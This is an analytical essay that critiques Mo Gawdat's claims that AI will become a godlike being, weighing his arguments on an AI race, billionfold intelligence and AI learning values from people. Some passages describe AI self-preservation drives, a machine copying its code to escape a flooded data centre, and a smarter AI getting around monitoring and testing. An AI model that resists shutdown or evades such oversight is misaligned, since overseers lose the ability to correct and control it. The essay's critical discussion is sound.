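In the Times interview, Gawdat used "God" to mean a being that people could neither control nor understand. Rifkind compares us to cockroaches trying to understand humans. Gawdat extended the comparison to feelings, saying that a cockroach may have felt lust but probably not awe, and that he expected AI to feel emotions just as far beyond ours. Elsewhere he used other animals. The IET's reviewer mentions flies compared with Einstein, and Gawdat told Thought Economics that people could come to matter as little to the planet's future as apes do now.

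This is a much smaller claim than most believers make about God, because it does not make AI the creator of the world or an object of worship. Gawdat explained the difference to Thought Economics with a video game analogy. An intelligent designer creates an Xbox and the game Halo, then sits down to play. AI came about inside the game, so it is subject to the game's rules and the designer is still above it. Gawdat did give AI one traditional role of God, saying it would "probably" act as a higher power that keeps people in check.

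### Other people's AI gods

Anthony Levandowski meant something similar by the word, but he founded a church to prepare for AI and worship it, while Gawdat asked people to behave better. Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that the coming machine would "effectively be a god", though not the kind that makes lightning or hurricanes. He asked what else one could call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He also hoped it would regard people as its "beloved elders", which is close to Gawdat's hope that AI will be fond of its parents.

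In a 2024 interview with the YouTube presenter Kane Sutter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it put him off when people in the industry talked about building "one true AI", as if they thought they were "creating God". He argued for many different AIs instead of a single supreme system. Gawdat's statement does not depend on there being only one superintelligent AI. In The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he said several might well arrive within months of each other.

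### How a God can also be a child

Gawdat calls AI both a God and a child, by which he means two stages of its development. RNZ's *Former Google executive warns about AI's threat to mankind* (2021), published two weeks after the Times profile, reports his view that AI was still a child but would surpass humanity in about eight years. On this view, people can influence it only before then. In 2023 he told Diary of a CEO that "you can't regulate an angry teenager", and that governments could regulate AI only until it became smarter than us.

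After that, people would depend on its goodwill. Gawdat gave Thought Economics the example of a superintelligence asked to solve climate change. If it didn't care about us, he said, it would get rid of humans because they cause the problem. If it cared, it would think "Mummy and Daddy are the problem, but I love Mummy and Daddy", and find them a way to enjoy Australia without burning fuel.

The argument behind this has four premises: competition makes AI unstoppable, AI will become a billion times smarter than people, it will act on its own, and it will learn its values from how people behave. Gawdat concludes that people must behave better. He himself organizes the material around what he calls the inevitables: AI will come, it will become much smarter than people, and bad things will happen. At the end of *Scary Smart* he adds a more cheerful one, that a very intelligent machine will see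 that creating out of abundance is smarter than creating out of scarcity.

### Whether competition makes AI unstoppable

Gawdat describes the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. If China stopped developing AI, the United States would gain by carrying on, and if China carried on, the United States could not risk stopping. He told Thought Economics that the same was true of Facebook and Google. He also said that a worldwide ban would only encourage a drug cartel to kidnap a few scientists and become the most powerful cartel in the world.

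*Scary Smart Summary*, from the commercial book-summary service Shortform, objects that Gawdat's predictions are "technological determinism", which treats a technology's effects on society as inevitable. That is a fair criticism of his claim that "bad things will happen", but less so of his claim about the race, since he explains why each competitor keeps going. A stronger objection is that governments can change the rules competitors face. They have limited nuclear and chemical weapons by treaty, with inspections to make cheating harder, although those agreements are far from perfect.

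His example of a 14-year-old programming in a garage is also weaker than it sounds, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres. Steven Bartlett said in the 2025 interview that about five to seven companies do this. Gawdat replied by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model, he said, did the job for a thirtieth of the cost and was free to download. Restrictions on a few large companies might therefore slow AI down without stopping it.

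Gawdat has sometimes argued as if something could be done. In 2023 he told Diary of a CEO that governments should tax AI-powered businesses at 98%, partly to slow them down and partly to support people who lost their jobs. Bartlett pointed out that developers would move to Dubai. "You're right," Gawdat said. "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" By 2025 he was calling the race the "first dilemma" instead of the first inevitable. The new name is better because people can sometimes find a way out of a dilemma.

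### What "a billion times smarter" would mean

A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 30 times is roughly 1.07 billion. The pace this requires depends on when the doubling starts. It could start in 2021, when Gawdat made the forecast, or in 2029, when he expected a machine to become the smartest being on Earth:

| Period | Years available | Time per doubling |
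|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2045 | 24 | 9.6 months |
| 2021 to 2049 | 28 | 11.2 months |
| 2029 to 2045 | 16 | 6.4 months |
| 2029 to 2049 | 20 | 8.0 months |

The later start suits his claim better, because a machine has to reach the human level before it can begin the 30 doublings that would make it a billion times smarter than people.

According to Summify's summary of Gawdat's 2025 conversation with Tom Bilyeu, the two men agreed that AI doubles in power every 5.7 to 5.9 months. At that rate, a billionfold increase takes about 14.5 years, or until around the end of 2039 if counted from 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but the summary does not explain what "power" measures.

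The number probably comes from Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Gawdat repeats. On the website for his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts' summary of the book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, shows that he was talking about the total computing capacity produced each year. A billion times as much computing is not the same as a machine a billion times smarter than a person.

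The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel says that by 2045 people will connect their brains to AI and enhance their own intelligence "a millionfold". Here the gain goes to people, and it is smaller than the earlier billion, taking only 20 doublings. Gawdat told Thought Economics that such a merger was "wishful thinking", because a superintelligence would have no reason to tie itself to a body that gets ill. He therefore uses Kurzweil's figure of a billion without the forecast that people will share in the gain.

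Computing capacity is growing at about the required speed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. At that rate, it would grow a billionfold in a little over 22 years. That would take 30 doublings at the same pace, but growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about two and a half times a year since 2024.

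Intelligence is harder to multiply than computing capacity. In 2023 Gawdat told Diary of a CEO that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155 and that a tenfold improvement would bring it to about 1,600. Multiplying an IQ score by ten has no clear meaning, because IQ scores rank people against each other, with an average of 100. Someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as the average person.

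His argument can do without the billion, however. It needs only machines that can reliably outwit the people trying to control them.

### Whether AI will act on its own

Gawdat told Thought Economics that technologies before AI and gene editing "conformed completely to our will", because computers ran the code exactly as people wrote it. With AI, he said, people teach the machine how to learn and cannot know what it will do with that ability. The first claim is open to doubt, because a program with a bug can run exactly as written and still do something its programmer didn't intend. The second claim has held up well, since AI agents now carry out long tasks without a person choosing each step.

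He usually goes further and says that AI has free will, awareness and feelings. He told Bartlett in 2023 that fear is the logic that "a moment in the future is less safe than this moment". A pufferfish responds to danger by puffing up, and he said a machine would also be showing fear if it detected a tidal wave approaching its data centre and copied its code to another one. But ordinary backup software could respond to a flood warning in the same way, and hardly anyone would call it frightened. Gawdat's definition leaves out what fear feels like, so it cannot settle the doubts about sentience.

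The danger Gawdat describes does not require AI to have feelings. According to Bradley Wogsland's 2023 blog review, *Scary Smart* attributes three instincts to AI: self-preservation, gathering resources and creative problem-solving. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would lead to similar drives. A machine cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and more resources usually help. Whether AI feels anything matters far more to Gawdat's other claim, that people should love AI and not enslave it.

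He is least convincing when he says that nobody tries to control AI. He told Thought Economics that no developer used the well-documented safeguards, such as sealing a system off or testing it in a simulation. AI companies now test their models in simulated settings and monitor what they do. But these methods are imperfect, and his claim that a smarter machine could get around them is harder to answer.

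### Where AI gets its values

In 2023 Gawdat told Diary of a CEO that people are shaping AI's ethics now by how they chat with it. Because of this premise, his warning about technology is also advice for everyone. In the extract from *Scary Smart* on his publisher's website, he tells people never to click on recommended content, to stop using deepfakes and to praise helpful AI in public. He learned to resist recommended content himself after he clicked on a few videos of women doing squats and his whole feed filled up with them.

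The machine in that story did learn from a person's behaviour, but it learned what would keep him watching, which is different from learning right from wrong. The company had built it to find out what people click on, and it would have done that just as efficiently if he had clicked on philosophy lectures.

Chatbots fit his theory better, since they do learn from what people write, but their developers then train them further and decide which behaviour to encourage. Gawdat partly acknowledges this in the extract, where he writes that AI will not think like the average human but like "economists, sales executives, soldiers, politicians and corporations". If so, those are the people who most need to behave well, since the rest of us have less influence on what AI learns.

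His own description of parenting supports the same conclusion. He writes in the extract that parents don't "spoon-feed" children every answer but teach them to find answers themselves. That is deliberate teaching, and only the developers can do much of it with a chatbot.

This weakens his plan to save the world by getting people to be more polite online. A single polite comment is a tiny part of what a model learns from, and developers can choose better training material without waiting for the public to improve.

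### Whether good parents would be enough

Gawdat told Bartlett that if Superman had turned out badly, we should blame his adoptive parents, Martha and Jonathan Kent. Wogsland, who loves Gawdat's optimism but finds it naïve, asks why a child with vastly more power than its parents would not end up like the one in *Brightburn*. In that 2019 horror film, a kind couple adopt a boy with powers like Superman's, and he becomes a killer. The film is a good reply to Gawdat because the parents do nearly everything right.

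Gawdat answers with the extra "inevitable" he adds at the end of the book. He told Diary of a CEO that people who care about destroying other species tend to be a little more intelligent than those who don't. He reasoned that a much smarter machine would therefore want to keep both rhinos and humans, though it might restrict our lifestyle. Bartlett objected that if humans were causing a catastrophe, removing them would be "very logical". Gawdat thought killing them would be "a stupid answer", but when Bartlett asked why, he could only say, "That's where intelligence leads me so far."

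He had also just admitted that some intelligent people don't care, and that the reason is "their value system", not their intelligence. This is a serious concession, because a machine could presumably also be intelligent and not care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

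If intelligence did lead to kindness, AI would have less need for parents. Gawdat answers in the extract that AI will find the right path on its own, and that our job is to speed it up or at least stop putting obstacles in its way. That makes his parenting advice more modest than the book's promise that readers can save the world.

Rifkind objected that if a few thousand powerful people will not change, there is no reason to expect everybody else to. In 2021 Gawdat had no real answer. Two years later he told Bartlett that not everyone had to change, because 1% of people would be enough for the machines to start disobeying the bad parents. He called this "my calculation" but did not show how he reached it. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, which is more realistic than eight billion but still far more than the few thousand Gawdat had given up on.

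Robitzki had a different complaint, that talk of a coming God "glosses over" the harm AI already does. He cited facial recognition and predictive policing, which had hurt underserved communities, and algorithms that entrench institutional racism. The complaint is unfair to the book, because Gawdat objects in the extract to biased loan decisions, CV scanning and excessive surveillance. But Robitzki also wrote that oversight and regulation could solve these problems, and Gawdat's argument has a real weakness on this point. In the extract, Gawdat dismisses votes and petitions as bureaucracies that "never lead to anything more than a count", and asks readers to rely on boycotts and their own example.

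### How his emphasis has changed

By 2023 Gawdat had become much keener on government action. He told Diary of a CEO that governments needed to act "now" and that people should protest in the streets. He had also become less worried about AI itself. "I'm not afraid of the machines," he said, because the biggest threat was what people would do with them. He put the chance of killer robots chasing people at zero, because humans would use such weapons on each other first. He could imagine an AI removing oxygen from the air to keep its circuits from rusting, or clearing New York of people to make room for data centres, but he put the chance of those at zero too, at least for the next 50 to 100 years.

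This changes how people's bad behaviour contributes to the danger. In the Times interview, it was dangerous mainly because an enormously powerful AI would copy it. In the later version, people use AI to do the damage themselves.

In August 2025 Gawdat told The Diary of a CEO that he had changed his mind and now considered a "human-induced dystopia" inescapable for the next 12 to 15 years, because AI would magnify "the evil that men can do". A little later he said that changing this was "completely within our hands", but that humanity lacked the awareness to do it. He also said that handing over to AI completely, which many people regard as the final disaster, would be "our salvation".

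The word "God" would suit this later view better than the one he held in 2021. When Rifkind met him, Gawdat feared that people were raising a God badly. By 2025 he hoped that it would arrive in time to rescue them from each other. He said he had "enough evidence" for this, but his hope depends on the doubtful idea that greater intelligence brings better values. A complete handover would also be very hard to reverse if he were wrong.

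At a conference in Baku at the end of November 2026, Gawdat still blamed people, not machines. The Astana Times's *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (2026) reports his view that technology is moving faster than human wisdom, ethics and empathy. He said AI could create "the ultimate abundance", and that the main obstacle was institutional and cultural, since those who run the present system have little reason to change it. He now also wanted schools to teach students to treat other people with more empathy and to use AI on problems nobody has solved.
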